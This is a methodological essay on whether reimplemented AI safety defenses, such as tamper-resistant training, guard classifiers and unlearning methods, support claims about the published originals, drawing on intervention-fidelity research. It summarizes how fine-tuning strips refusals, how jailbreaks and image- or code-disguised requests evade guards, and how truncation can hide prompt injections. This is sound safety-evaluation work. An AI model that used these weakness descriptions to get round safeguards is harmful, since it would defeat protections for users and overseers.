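# When a Reimplemented AI Safety Defense Still Supports Claims About the Original: Applying Intervention Fidelity

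## Background: safety defenses, reimplemented baselines and intervention fidelity

An AI safety defense is a method meant to make an AI model or system safer by changing its training, its weights, or the software around it. Researchers who propose a new defense usually compare it with older ones. They often build their own version of an older method, called a reimplementation, and report its score under the published name, even though the two may differ. Behavioral scientists face the same problem when a clinic or school runs a therapy or prevention program that someone else designed, because a sound program can fail if it is delivered badly. They have developed ways to measure *intervention fidelity*, the degree to which the delivered program matches its designers' intentions.

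A comparison by Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, is typical. They introduced SEAM, a defense for language models whose weights an attacker can download and alter. Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, can remove an ordinary chat model's refusals if the examples are harmful. SEAM trains the model so that the same fine-tuning ruins its general abilities instead. Wang and colleagues attacked SEAM and several published defenses on Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, with 1,000 harmful examples over 250 training steps, and repeated the attack at learning rates up to ten times the lowest one. SEAM had the lowest harmfulness score of all the defenses, while most of the others failed as the learning rate rose. The defenses it outperformed included TAR, which *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) had proposed as a way to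 build safeguards that survive this kind of tampering.

Wang and colleagues trained the TAR model in their comparison themselves. Their appendix lists the AdamW optimizer, a learning rate of 0.00002, 750 steps, and a weight of 4 on the part of the training objective that rewards tamper resistance. That weight matches the original paper, which reports nearly 10 percent better resistance at 4 than at 1. But the list does not name the code used for each baseline, and it gives only one configuration for TAR, whereas Wang and colleagues chose SEAM's main settings by grid search, a systematic trial of combinations. The model weights that TAR's inventors released, which *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later tested, are for a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A weak score for the reimplementation might therefore come from TAR itself, from using TAR on Llama-2, or from a training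 run that left out something TAR needs, and the harmfulness curves would look the same in each case.

### Defenses and how studies score them

What a reimplementer has to reproduce depends on where the defense acts. *Adversarial training* trains the model on attacks so that it learns to withstand them. *Unlearning* tries to remove the influence of particular data, called the forget set, without affecting the model's other abilities. A *guard classifier* is a separate model that reads each request and blocks unsafe ones before they reach the main model. *Input smoothing* runs the model on several slightly altered copies of a request and takes a vote. *Tamper-resistant training*, which includes TAR, simulates fine-tuning attacks during training so that safeguards hold when someone with access to the weights mounts a real one.

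In a comparative study, the *baseline* is the existing method, and the *base model* is the model to which the researchers apply a defense. The usual measure of safety is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful test requests or attacks that succeed, so a lower rate is safer. It means little without *over-refusal*, the share of harmless requests that the system refuses or blocks, because a system that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. For example, in *AISafetyLab*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested a filter called Erase Check, which screens versions of a request with words removed. The filter cut the average attack success rate from 61.2 to 23.1 percent but refused 99.6 percent of the harmless requests.

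Scores also vary with the *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training or test run. Wang and colleagues repeated their core experiment with 20 seeds. After the mildest attack, the undefended model's harmfulness averaged 47.3 with a standard deviation of 6.5, so a gap of a few points between two single runs could be due to chance.

### Why comparative studies rebuild defenses

Researchers who want to compare against a defense with no public code must reimplement it from its description or leave it out. *SoK* (2025), a review of defenses against backdoors (hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model), reports that about 80 percent of the papers it covers provide source code. In *Blind, Not Weak*, a study of guards for models that read images, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) left out a detector called ReCon, which fit their setting but had no public implementation.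 Even when code is available, it can take considerable effort to set up the right software environment and adapt a method to new data and new models, as Zhang and Lei's team note in *AISafetyLab*.

Released weights are useful only for studying the same base model. TAR works by altering a model's weights, so a study of Llama-2 needs a new training run, whether it uses the original code or a reimplementation.

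Published scores for different defenses can rarely be compared directly. Hossain and colleagues listed the tests used to evaluate four defenses against tampering and harmful use. Vaccine's developers measured harm with the BeaverTails dataset, while LAT's developers used the StrongREJECT benchmark and GPT-4 as a judge. The developers of TAR and Representation Routing used none of these. Running every method on the same base model, with the same attacks and scorer, makes the scores comparable.

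Standardizing settings across defenses can reduce fidelity, because the original work may have had a reason for choosing a different setting. In *AISafetyLab*, Zhang and Lei's team limited the training data to about 1,000 examples for each training-based defense. *Landseer* (2026), a toolkit for combining machine-learning defenses, instead keeps the optimizer and learning-rate schedule from each defense's own paper, but acknowledges that a difference between two defenses may then come from the optimizer. Using the same settings for every defense makes a comparison fairer but slightly less faithful to the originals, and it seems unlikely that any test setup avoids this tradeoff entirely.

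Toolkits have become a common way to reimplement defenses once and share the result. AISafetyLab contains 13 attacks and 16 defenses, of which 13 act while the model is answering and 3 act in training. Its developers reorganized the methods into one codebase, so a user who selects SmoothLLM, the best-known form of input smoothing, runs the toolkit's version. On Vicuna-7B, an older chat model the developers chose for its weak safety, this version lowered the average attack success rate from 61.2 to 43.5 percent. But against PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps refining the harmful prompt, the rate rose from 64 to 82 percent. That increase is nine of the 50 harmful requests in the test set, and chance may explain part of it. It may also reflect a real weakness of smoothing or a fault in this particular version, and the table of results is not enough to tell which.

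The corresponding toolkit for unlearning is *OpenUnlearning*, which brings together 13 algorithms, 16 evaluations and three benchmarks. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) built it partly because existing versions of the methods were inconsistent. They point out that NPO, a method that trains a model away from its answers on the forget set, had one formulation in the code for the TOFU benchmark (questions about 200 invented authors) and a different one for MUSE (news articles and books). Two papers could therefore each report a score for NPO after training with different objectives. A shared toolkit avoids this by fixing one version, but if that version departs from the original, every study that uses it departs in the same way.

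Hossain and colleagues' toolkit includes reimplementations of seven defenses, including TAR, but their experiments on five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct used weights released by the defenses' developers. They tried 40 configurations of each attack and kept those that lowered the model's score on a test of general ability by at most a tenth. For all 21 models they examined, including the defended ones, at least one attack pushed harmfulness above 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results support the claim that determined tampering defeats TAR without relying on a reimplementation, but the claim that SEAM outperforms TAR on Llama-2 still depends on a reimplementation of TAR.

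### Intervention fidelity in behavioral science

Evaluators of social programs faced this problem decades earlier and were slow to address it. *Implementation Fidelity* (Rhoads, Montrosse-Moorhead and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1985 review by Lipsey and colleagues in which over 70 percent of the studies gave no information, or only a general remark, about the strength and integrity of the treatment.

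The scheme that evaluators have used most since then comes from Dane and Schneider's 1998 review of 162 evaluations, published between 1980 and 1994, of programs for behavioral, social and academic problems. They argued that any study of fidelity should examine five dimensions. *Adherence* is the extent to which staff delivered the components prescribed in the program manual. *Exposure*, or dosage, is the number, length and frequency of sessions. *Quality of delivery* is how staff delivered the program, apart from its content, including whether they were prepared and believed in it. *Participant responsiveness* is how much participants took part and how enthusiastic they were. *Program differentiation* was, for Dane and Schneider, a check that the comparison group had not received parts of the treatment.

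Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, kept these five and changed how they relate to one another. Earlier reviewers had disagreed over whether an evaluator could choose one dimension or had to measure them all. Carroll and colleagues answered that the dimensions do different jobs:

- Adherence is the measure of fidelity itself, and it includes dose. An evaluator compares what staff delivered with the prescribed content, frequency, duration and coverage, where coverage means the share of the intended recipients whom the program reached.
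- Quality of delivery and responsiveness are moderators: they raise or lower the adherence that a program achieves. Carroll and colleagues added two more, the complexity of the intervention and the support that staff receive, such as manuals and training.
- Differentiation leaves the measurement altogether and becomes the search for essential components, the parts without which the intervention loses its intended effect. That is research on the intervention, and it does not tell an evaluator whether a particular team delivered it.

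In one of their examples of measuring adherence, staff at a residential program for adolescents with substance-abuse problems logged their hours, and only about half the required time had gone into the prescribed activities. Poor results from such a program would be little evidence about its design, and evaluators call it a Type III error to blame the design anyway.

Carroll and colleagues built their framework from a literature review and said that it needed empirical testing. It is useful for defenses mainly because it separates adherence from quality. A team that moves a defense to a new base model can include every component and train for the full number of steps, but still tune the defense badly. A reader who knows only that "the reimplementation was poor" cannot tell whether the team tuned it badly or forgot a term in the loss function.

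### From programs to defenses

Each dimension becomes a question that a reader can put to a study with a reimplemented baseline.

| Dimension | Question about the reimplemented defense |
|---|---|
| Adherence | Are the prescribed components present, and does each do what the description says? |
| Dosage | How much of the defense did the team apply, for how long, and to what share of its targets? |
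| Responsiveness, here *receipt* | Did the defense produce the intended immediate change in the model? |
| Quality of delivery | How well did the team carry out the prescribed components, and above all how well did it tune them? |
| Differentiation | Which components carry the effect, and what separates the defense from its rivals and from no defense at all? |

Responsiveness needs the most adaptation because a model has no enthusiasm to measure. The table instead uses the term *receipt*, from fidelity research on whether participants received a treatment at all. For unlearning, checking receipt means testing whether the model has lost the targeted knowledge, before anyone tries to restore it.

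Dosage also needs care, since guards have no therapy sessions to count. Coverage is often the part that matters for them. In tests on encoded requests, *Blind, Not Weak* presented text-only guards with harmful requests drawn as images. The guards blocked none of them, because the harmful text never reached the classifier. When Zhang and colleagues added a step that transcribed the image, the blocking rate rose to between 67 and 90 percent. The first result alone would have made the guards look like bad classifiers. The added step also raised the blocking rate for harmless requests, by 9 points on one pairing of guard and model and by 69 on another.

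The table applies the framework to a field it was not written for, and the table is not an established standard. Rhoads and colleagues would also question whether one fixed list can serve every case. Their example is Japanese lesson study, in which small teams of teachers plan, observe and discuss a lesson together. The teachers decide how often to meet, because the program's theory holds that they need this control, so an evaluator who looks for a prescribed number of meetings will not find one. Rhoads and colleagues contrast fixed lists with an approach that derives the measures from a theory of how the particular program works. Their objection also applies to safety defenses. Training steps are a sensible unit of dose for TAR but a meaningless one for a guard that a team downloads and runs unchanged, so the five questions can stay the same across defenses only if the measurements change.

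A few earlier papers have tried to bring similar ideas into machine learning. *Blind, Not Weak* reports what it calls an implementation-fidelity audit, which found that two defense baselines deviated from the methods they were named after. *Trustworthiness Preservation by Copies of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) treats copying formally and distinguishes copies that change the learning algorithm from copies that change the training data.

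Perhaps the nearest precedent is *algorithm fidelity*, a term that Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* for algorithms that keep learning from participants' responses during a trial. They define it as the algorithm's responsibility to safeguard participants and to preserve the scientific usefulness of the data for later analysis. The definition builds on the engineering notions of quality control and data quality, not on Dane and Schneider's dimensions. It also concerns whether an algorithm meets the needs of its trial, whereas the question for a reimplemented defense is whether it matches a published one.

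Their worked example is still close to the problem. In a trial called Oralytics, an algorithm decided twice a day whether to send each of 70 participants a prompt about brushing their teeth, and it updated itself weekly from the results. If any step failed, the system fell back on sending prompts with a fixed probability of one half. A participant who spent weeks on the fallback would have received an unpersonalized treatment in a trial of a personalized one, and researchers could have discovered this only from the system's records.

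## What "the original defense" means and which claims are at stake

Judging how faithful a copy is requires first deciding what counts as the original. For a therapy or a school program, the original is usually the manual. A published AI defense can exist in up to four forms, which sometimes conflict, so a copy can be faithful to one but not another.

### Four things called "the original"

The name of a defense can refer to:

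- the paper's description, meaning the text, equations and settings from which a reader could rebuild the method;
- the released code, which carries out one particular reading of that description;
- the released weights, meaning a specific model that the developers trained with the defense or, for a guard, the trained classifier itself;
- the system in deployment, which includes the software around the model, the thresholds for blocking, and any exemptions for particular users.

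Released implementations with the same name can differ, as the TOFU and MUSE versions of NPO do, so a team that copies one exactly has departed from the other.

Code also does not establish which weights a study used. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) tested two released classifiers for detecting prompt injection, meaning instructions an attacker hides in material the model will read. The researchers recorded the classifiers' names but not their revisions, and they acknowledge that matching source code and configurations do not show that the weights are identical. TAR's developers released two versions of their defended model, so "the released TAR weights" is also ambiguous.

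Weights also behave differently depending on the system around them. One of the two classifiers flagged none of 19 test attacks. But the researchers had joined all the files of each attack and cut the text off at 512 tokens (words or parts of words), so the classifier may never have received the malicious part. A product that uses the same weights but splits the text into smaller pieces could get a different result.

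The deployed system is the form that changes most often. The AI company Anthropic protects its Claude models with guards called Constitutional Classifiers. When Anthropic deployed them in 2025, it expected to revise them rapidly as people discovered new *jailbreaks*, prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The classifiers were also only part of the system. The safeguards Anthropic listed that May included more powerful classifiers that run offline, and some users could use models without the blocking.

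The safeguards around Claude Fable 5 changed at least three times in the summer of 2026, so a perfect copy from early June would have been out of date by September. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a layer that Anthropic has used since June, in which the model rates the safety of each conversation right after responding. The model then returned from a suspension with a new classifier aimed at one jailbreak technique, as Poireault (2026) reported on July 1 in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August 7 Anthropic had cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms.

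### Anthropic's comparison with its own earlier system

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how Anthropic builds these guards. Researchers write a "constitution", a list of rules about which content is allowed. A language model generates training examples from the rules, and the researchers use these examples to train one classifier for users' prompts and another for the guarded model's responses. The paper leaves out some details for security, so an outsider could not rebuild the system exactly from the text.

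*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares its new designs with "our implementation" of the previous generation. Although the company itself has the data, the code and many of the same staff, this implementation does not match any of the systems in the 2025 paper. In the table below, a *universal jailbreak* is a single strategy that gets detailed answers to most or all of the harmful questions in a subject area.

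| Version | Refusals of ordinary traffic | Result under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 prototype | About 44% | No universal jailbreak in an estimated 3,000 or more hours of human attacks |
| 2025 improved version, same subject area | About 1.74% | Lower attack success than the prototype on a sample of those attacks, but the attackers had not targeted this version |
| 2025 chemical-weapons version | 0.38 points more than with no classifiers | Blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts |
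| "Last generation", as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attack queries |

Whether the rebuilt system is faithful depends on which row a reader compares it to. Four of the attacks on the rebuilt system drew answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail that an unguarded model gives. No attack on the 2025 prototype did that for its ten questions. But the prototype refused almost half of ordinary traffic, which would have made it impractical as a product. Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds to refuse only 0.1 percent of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. The rebuilt system is far more permissive than the prototype and closer to the chemical-weapons version, although it covers more subjects than that version and uses a smaller model to check responses.

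Whether anyone broke the original depends on which test is meant. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web post about the same work, reports that one participant found a universal jailbreak during a week-long public demonstration, after tests of the prototype had turned up none.

The rebuilt system was the baseline for a new design called an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt. In the older design, one classifier reads responses alone, so an attacker can have the model disguise a harmful answer in harmless words. Attackers found two serious vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier in 226,000 queries, or 0.00885 per thousand, compared with 0.01871 for the rebuilt system. Cunningham and colleagues describe this as 2.2 times fewer, though their own rates give 2.1. The ratio is uncertain because there were so few vulnerabilities. If the two designs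 were equally vulnerable, a result at least this favorable to the new one would occur by chance about one time in four.

The two systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old design and Claude Opus 4 for the new one. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because the 2025 results suggest that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. The attack program also changed for the final production system, which had one serious vulnerability in 198,000 queries. The company replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with grading criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. The extra information and higher reward probably made the test harder for the new system by helping attackers, but the effect of replacing the four questions is unknown.

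This comparison modestly supports the design claim that reading prompts and responses together is safer than reading them separately, because Anthropic trained both systems on the same kind of data and calibrated them to the same refusal rate. The comparison provides much less support for claims about the 2025 prototype, which nobody attacked again.

The choice of original has a larger effect on the refusal figures. Anthropic's public announcement, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the production system's refusal rate of 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop from the original. That is correct if the original is the chemical-weapons version, whose published figure is 0.38 percentage points. Measured against the rebuilt system's 0.073 percent, the drop is about 32 percent. The published figure is also a different kind of measurement, because it is an increase over the unguarded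 model in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The increase amounts to 19 conversations, and Anthropic said at the time that it was not statistically significant. The announcement therefore uses the rebuilt system as the baseline for robustness and the published one for refusals, and a reader could easily take them for the same system.

### Copies by outsiders, and direct and conceptual replication

Researchers outside the company that built a defense like this one have to approximate it, because they have neither its weights nor its training data. Astroware AI did so in *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a guard with publicly available weights and describes Anthropic's classifiers as a closed system. HaloGuard takes three elements from those classifiers: a written constitution that determines what the training data covers, synthetic examples generated from that constitution, and careful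 attention to harmless examples.

HaloGuard differs from Anthropic's system in many other ways. Its constitution has 46 policies and 2,940 subcategories and covers a much wider range of harms. The developers trained it from Qwen3.5, a family of open models, and paired the harmful examples with harmless ones on the same topic. HaloGuard checks only prompts, whereas Anthropic's system also checks responses. This difference could matter a great deal, because when Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of their red-team attacks, a prompt classifier alone cut the success rate from about 14 percent to 2 percent, and adding a response classifier reduced it to 0.5 percent.

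On seven public benchmarks, the smaller HaloGuard model missed 9.5 percent of harmful prompts on average and flagged 4.3 percent of harmless ones. Its developers claim only to work in the spirit of Anthropic's method, so these figures can support claims about a model built in that spirit, but not the claim that Anthropic's own classifiers miss about a tenth of harmful prompts.

Psychologists distinguish *direct replication*, which repeats the original procedure as closely as possible, from *conceptual replication*, which tests the same idea with a different procedure. Suppose an experiment finds that people who have skipped lunch give away less money in a laboratory game. Running the same game with the same fasting period is a direct replication, while measuring how much hungry shoppers give to a charity collector is a conceptual one. If the shoppers give less, that supports the idea that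 hunger reduces generosity, but the laboratory result could still have been a fluke. If they do not, a defender of the original experiment can argue that the changed procedure explains the different result.

HaloGuard is a conceptual replication. Its scores are evidence that a written constitution can generate good training data for a guard, but they don't test Anthropic's own procedure, and bad scores wouldn't have tested it either.

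Machine learning's own terms do not separate the two kinds. In *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024) reviewed 101 papers. They call it *reproducibility* when a different team gets the published results with the authors' code and data, and *replicability* when that team uses different code, different data or both. Replicability therefore covers both a careful rebuild tested on the original benchmark and something as loose as HaloGuard. *Adaptability*, the focus of only 4 percent of the papers, means running the original code on new data. Moving TAR's own code to a new base model is probably closest to this.

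### Four claims and what each one assumes

Studies use reimplementations to support four kinds of claim about an original defense. In each case, researchers observe how the copy performs, but to apply the result to the original they need a further premise, which the copy's fidelity must justify.

| Claim about the original | What the study observed | Premise that fidelity must secure | Effect of a copy that is too weak |
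|---|---|---|---|
| A new method beats it | The new method beat the copy | The original's lead over the copy, if any, is smaller than the new method's lead | Inflates the new method's advantage, or creates one |
| It fails a test | The copy failed | The copy had everything the original needs to pass | Can produce a false failure |
| It works in a new setting | The copy worked there | The copy worked because of the original's components, not because of something the new team added or changed | Makes success harder to obtain |
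| It ranks above or below other defenses | The copies finished in a certain order | Losses in copying were too small, or too similar across the defenses, to change the order | Moves it down and moves others up |

All four also require a test that measures protection and not just a tendency to refuse, and researchers who say which original they mean.

A new method can still be better than the original defense even if the comparison used an imperfect copy of the original. Suppose attacks succeed 20 percent of the time against the new method and 35 percent against the copy. If attacks would have succeeded 30 percent of the time against the original, the new method is still better, but by 10 percentage points instead of 15. If they would have succeeded only 15 percent of the time, the new method is worse. Because the comparison of SEAM with TAR used a single training configuration for TAR, we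 can't tell which case applies.

A claim that a defense fails doesn't need the premise if researchers test the released weights, as Hossain and colleagues did with TAR. But a failure of those weights isn't automatically a failure of the method the original paper describes, which someone might implement more successfully on another model.

Poor copying has the opposite effect on claims about new settings. If a rough port of a defense still protects a new base model, a careful one would probably do at least as well, so success with a weak copy can be strong evidence. But the success may have another cause. The new team may have added training data, the base model may already have been hard to attack, or the copy may refuse nearly everything, as Erase Check did in AISafetyLab. Testing the same base model without the defense would catch the second problem, and counting refusals of harmless requests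 would catch the third, but neither would reveal the effect of added training data.

Rankings depend on fidelity more than any other claim does because they combine many comparisons. An order of five defenses contains ten pairs, and the premise has to hold for each of them. If a bad copy drops the second-best defense to last place, three others move up without any new evidence about them. Giving every defense the same training budget does not solve this, because the limit may barely weaken one method but remove most of another's effect.

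People who combine published results inherit these errors. Carroll and colleagues point out that reviewers of social programs often lack data on fidelity and may pool results from programs that share a name but were delivered differently. A survey of defenses could do the same if it takes its TAR or NPO scores from several papers.

### Type III error

A Type I error is finding an effect that does not exist, and a Type II error is missing a real one. Program evaluators added the Type III error, in which researchers measure the outcome correctly but draw the wrong conclusion about its cause. The term dates back to at least 1982, when Rezmovic's *Program implementation and evaluation results* reexamined it in a field experiment. It usually covers only null results that researchers wrongly blame on the intervention, and *We start where we are* uses it in this sense.

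A false claim that a defense fails fits this definition, and more data will not correct it. If a reimplementation leaves a term out of the loss function, running it with 20 seeds gives a precise estimate of how badly the faulty version performs.

Some evaluators use the term more broadly. *The housing first model (HFM) fidelity index*, which concerns housing programs for people who use drugs, also applies it to good outcomes that evaluators credit to a model that staff never fully implemented. The equivalent for defenses is a success in a new setting that came from something other than the published method.

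Anthropic came close to a Type III error in its 2025 tests. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. When Sharma and colleagues investigated, they found a fault in the surrounding software that let attackers receive up to 128 more tokens of a response after the classifier had flagged it. Blaming the classifier would have been wrong, but the system as Anthropic was running it did fail, because the attacker still received the text. Whether a conclusion counts as a Type III error can therefore depend on whether "the original" means the classifier or the whole system.

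Even with good records, it is not always possible to tell whether an intervention failed because of its design or its delivery. Mann, Shaw and colleagues (2019), in *Can implementation failure or intervention failure explain the result*, studied a trial in British general practices called 3D. The trial offered patients with three or more long-term conditions a comprehensive review every six months and found no improvement in their quality of life. Only 49 percent of the patients received both intended reviews, which suggests a delivery problem. But completed reviews contained over 90 percent of the prescribed components. Some clinicians treated the reviews as a box-ticking exercise, and the trial team's short training had not prepared staff for the planning part.

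Mann and colleagues analyzed delivery without knowing the trial's outcome, so the disappointing result could not bias their judgment. They concluded that both explanations were partly right, because weaknesses in the program's design had contributed to its poor delivery. Similarly, if several competent teams follow a paper's description of a defense and cannot get it to work, that is evidence against the description, even if the developers' released weights perform well.

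## Adherence: whether the code does what the method prescribes

The first thing to check in a reimplementation is adherence, because careful tuning cannot make up for a component that is missing or computes the wrong thing. A reimplemented defense adheres to the original if it meets four conditions:

- every component that the original prescribes is present;
- each component computes the quantity it is supposed to compute;
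- each component sees only the information it would have in the original;
- the new team has added nothing that the method rules out.

Missing components are the most familiar problem. The condition about information is easier to overlook, because the surrounding software can pass a hint even to a component that is an exact copy.

Some departures from the prescribed method are harmless. Carroll and colleagues accept local changes to a social program as long as its essential components remain. If nobody knows which components are essential, they require fidelity to the whole program. The same default makes sense for a defense whose components nobody has tested separately.

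### From trained observers to software tests

In behavioral research, trained observers often score adherence by watching a session or a recording and filling in a checklist drawn from the program manual. Carroll and colleagues describe an evaluation of a thirteen-session parenting course for stepfamilies. Each session had its own set materials, and trained coders rated from videotapes how closely the educators had followed the prescribed content. In an exercise program for women with hip fractures, the designers watched the trainers and gave them feedback, which corrected departures while the program was still running. Other evaluators rely on interviews, surveys or logs, which are cheaper but depend on staff reporting accurately on their own work.

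Software is easier to inspect than therapy in one respect, because a program's code specifies what it will do every time, while observers can usually watch only some of a therapist's sessions. Researchers can do a *line-by-line audit*, reading the copy alongside the paper or the released code and noting every difference, much as an observer works through a checklist. They can also use *differential testing*, which means giving the same input to the original program and the copy and comparing the outputs. For a defense that involves training, the outputs to compare are the loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, and its gradient, which determines how each training step changes the model.

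### An audit that changed two claims

Zhang and colleagues did an audit of this kind before submitting *Blind, Not Weak*, comparing every attack and defense they had implemented with its published description and reference code. Four attack encoders (the programs that disguise a harmful request) and two defense baselines departed from the methods they were named after. Two of the faulty encoders belonged to attacks in the main test suite, one that presents the request as a programming task and one that displays it as text in an image.

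The team corrected all six programs and collected 76 cells again, each cell being one attack's score against one configuration on 100 harmful requests. The study's main measure is an ensemble score, which counts a request as a success for the attacker if any of eleven attacks works. Of the 36 ensemble contrasts affected by the errors, 35 were statistically indistinguishable from their earlier values.

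That is less reassuring than it sounds, because each ensemble score has a margin of error of 8 to 10 points, so a moderate change could go undetected. The team had run the whole grid three times with the faulty encoders, and 17 of the 32 corrected scores fell outside the range of those runs. The largest rise was 9 points. The corrected attacks were stronger, so the faulty ones had made the defenses look safer than they were.

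Two claims about the team's own defense changed in strength. The defense adds a step that transcribes images and restates disguised requests in plain language before the guard reads them. After the correction, this step on its own no longer had a statistically significant benefit with any guard once the study adjusted for multiple comparisons. With the guard LlamaGuard-3, the step raised the attack success rate from 66 to 78 percent on one of the two models tested. The study had found no significant effect there when it used the faulty attacks.

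The correction also led Zhang and colleagues to withdraw their explanation of how the added step affected a guard called WildGuard. With the faulty version of the programming attack, adding the step had reduced the share of attacks that WildGuard blocked from 38 to 28 percent, and they had concluded that turning code into prose removed a signal the guard was using. With the corrected attack, the share fell only from 28 to 27 percent. Such explanations are probably more vulnerable to adherence errors than the main comparisons are, because they often depend on a single attack.

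One of the errors still affects a published result. CIDER is a detector that removes noise from an image and checks whether the image's similarity to the accompanying text changes. The team's first copy computed that similarity in the wrong embedding space (the numerical representation of text and images). They fixed the code but did not rerun the experiment. The faulty copy could barely tell attacks from harmless images. It ranked a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless image 51.5 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

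Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this result applies only to their implementation and that a faithful one might do better. But elsewhere in the same supplement, they state that every number dates from after the audit, and they use CIDER's score to argue that detectors of its kind cannot catch these attacks. They may be right, since CIDER is designed to detect adversarial noise and these images contain none. The score from the faulty implementation adds almost no support to that reasoning, which rests on CIDER's design.

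Reading code will not reveal every failure either. One attack in the suite used a second language model to translate the harmful requests, and for 26 of the 100 requests that model returned a refusal instead of a translation. The files contained the expected number of entries, so the team discovered the problem only by reading the translations. They did not fix it, but estimated its effect by dropping the attack, which changed the ensemble scores by 0 to 6 points.

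The team was also auditing its own work, so although the audit was as detailed as an observer's checklist, it lacked the independence of an outside coder.

### Components that see too much

The audit found that both published defenses used as main baselines had information that no real defender would have. SemanticSmooth paraphrases an incoming request several times, collects the model's answer to each version, and has an internal judge vote on which kind of answer to return. ECSO has the model check its own first answer and, if it looks unsafe, try again from a text description of the image. Both defenses consult the user's request while deciding. The test software had given them the original harmful request in plain language, but a deployed defense would receive only the disguised version and would have to recognize the disguise, which is most of the difficulty.

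Removing this information changed the baselines' ensemble attack success rates by between −4 and +7 points, and made the baselines look weaker in three of four comparisons. The effect was larger when Zhang and colleagues placed SemanticSmooth behind the strictest version of their own defense. Attacks succeeded 21 percent of the time when the internal judge received the plain request and 30 percent when it received what a defender would see, so the error had made the system look 9 points safer.

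This limits how much a rough copy's success in a new setting can show about the original. That success is strong evidence only if copying errors weaken a defense, but an error that leaks information can make the copy stronger than the original.

Leaks can also distort measurements of over-refusal. To measure it for images, the team displayed harmless requests as pictures and meant to leave the requests out of the accompanying text, but one version of the test data still included them there. A text-only guard blocked 74 percent of those harmless images when the text was present and none after it was removed. The team then added an automatic check that the text is absent from every set of results.

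Researchers sometimes give a component extra information on purpose. In *K-Bench*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested unlearning methods on models that act as agents, looking things up and using tools before they answer. ECO performed best on two of their three base models. It uses a trained classifier to recognize requests about the forgotten material and garbles them before the model processes them. For their test, Yu, Jiang and colleagues replaced the classifier's predictions with the correct labels. They disclose this and treat ECO's score as an upper bound on what such a method could achieve.

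O3, another method they tested, also has to recognize which requests concern the forgotten material. When it always recognized them, the agent leaked none of the secrets. When its recognition was no better than chance, the agent leaked on 35 percent of requests, compared with 68 percent without any unlearning method. A copy with a perfect detector can therefore show that the rest of the method works, but not how well the complete method would perform.

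### Differential tests of ported unlearning methods

Yu and colleagues ported most of their methods from released code or the OpenUnlearning toolkit, and they also used differential testing to check whether each port still computed the right loss. They saved a model's outputs on a fixed batch of text, including its *logits*, the raw scores it gives to each possible next token. They then ran the reference version and the port on these saved outputs and compared the losses and gradients. Since the inputs were identical, any difference had to come from the code.

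The comparison needs both numbers because two losses can agree on one batch of text and still update the model in different directions, while losses that always differ by a constant train it in exactly the same way.

The table gives the difference in loss, followed by the difference in gradient, for each base model. The team set the tolerance for both at 0.00001.

| Port | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3.5-9B | Explanation |
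|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKU and LLMU | 0.185; 0.034 | 0.113; 0.020 | 0.191; 0.042 | Deliberate correction to the treatment of padding |
| UNDIAL, as released in OpenUnlearning | 1.740; 0.013 | 1.755; 0.008 | 1.077; 0.009 | Errors in the toolkit's loss function |
| LoKU | 0; 0.000004 | 0; 0 | 0; 0.00017 | Unknown for Qwen3.5-9B |
| SimNPO | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | Within tolerance | None needed |
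| ME+AP, MemFlex, SatImp, SOUL, ULD and WGA | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | None needed |

A difference of exactly zero might mean that a port is perfect, or that the test accidentally compared a program with itself. To rule out the second possibility, the team took a port with exact agreement and multiplied its loss by 1.001. The test detected this change on all three base models, and it detected a multiplication by 1.0001 on two of them. The zeros therefore mean agreement to roughly one part in ten thousand.

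This check also helps interpret the loss differences in the table, which Yu and colleagues call relative. A purely relative measure would have given 0.001 for the larger change, but the test recorded about 0.0001 to 0.00015. The figures evidently also depend on the size of the loss, so 0.185 does not mean that the losses differ by 18.5 percent.

The loss alone also doesn't show which port has departed furthest. On Llama-3.1-8B, UNDIAL's difference in loss is more than nine times that of SKU and LLMU, but its difference in gradient is less than half as large. The gradient figures are absolute, so they partly reflect how large each method's gradients are to begin with. Only a full training run can establish how much the final unlearning score would change.

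The LoKU result is harder to interpret. Its loss matches exactly on Qwen3.5-9B, but its gradient differs by 17 times the tolerance, and the team could not find out why. The difference is much smaller than the 0.042 for SKU and LLMU, and it may be only rounding. But LoKU also scored highest of the twenty ranked methods on that base model. Training the released version and the port from the same starting point would show whether the difference matters.

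The study lists 79 combinations of port and base model, and 29 of them have no differential testing result. Some of these ports call the released code directly, so a comparison would automatically show zero difference. Others have a loss that depends on more than the saved outputs, or have no original program that the team could run.

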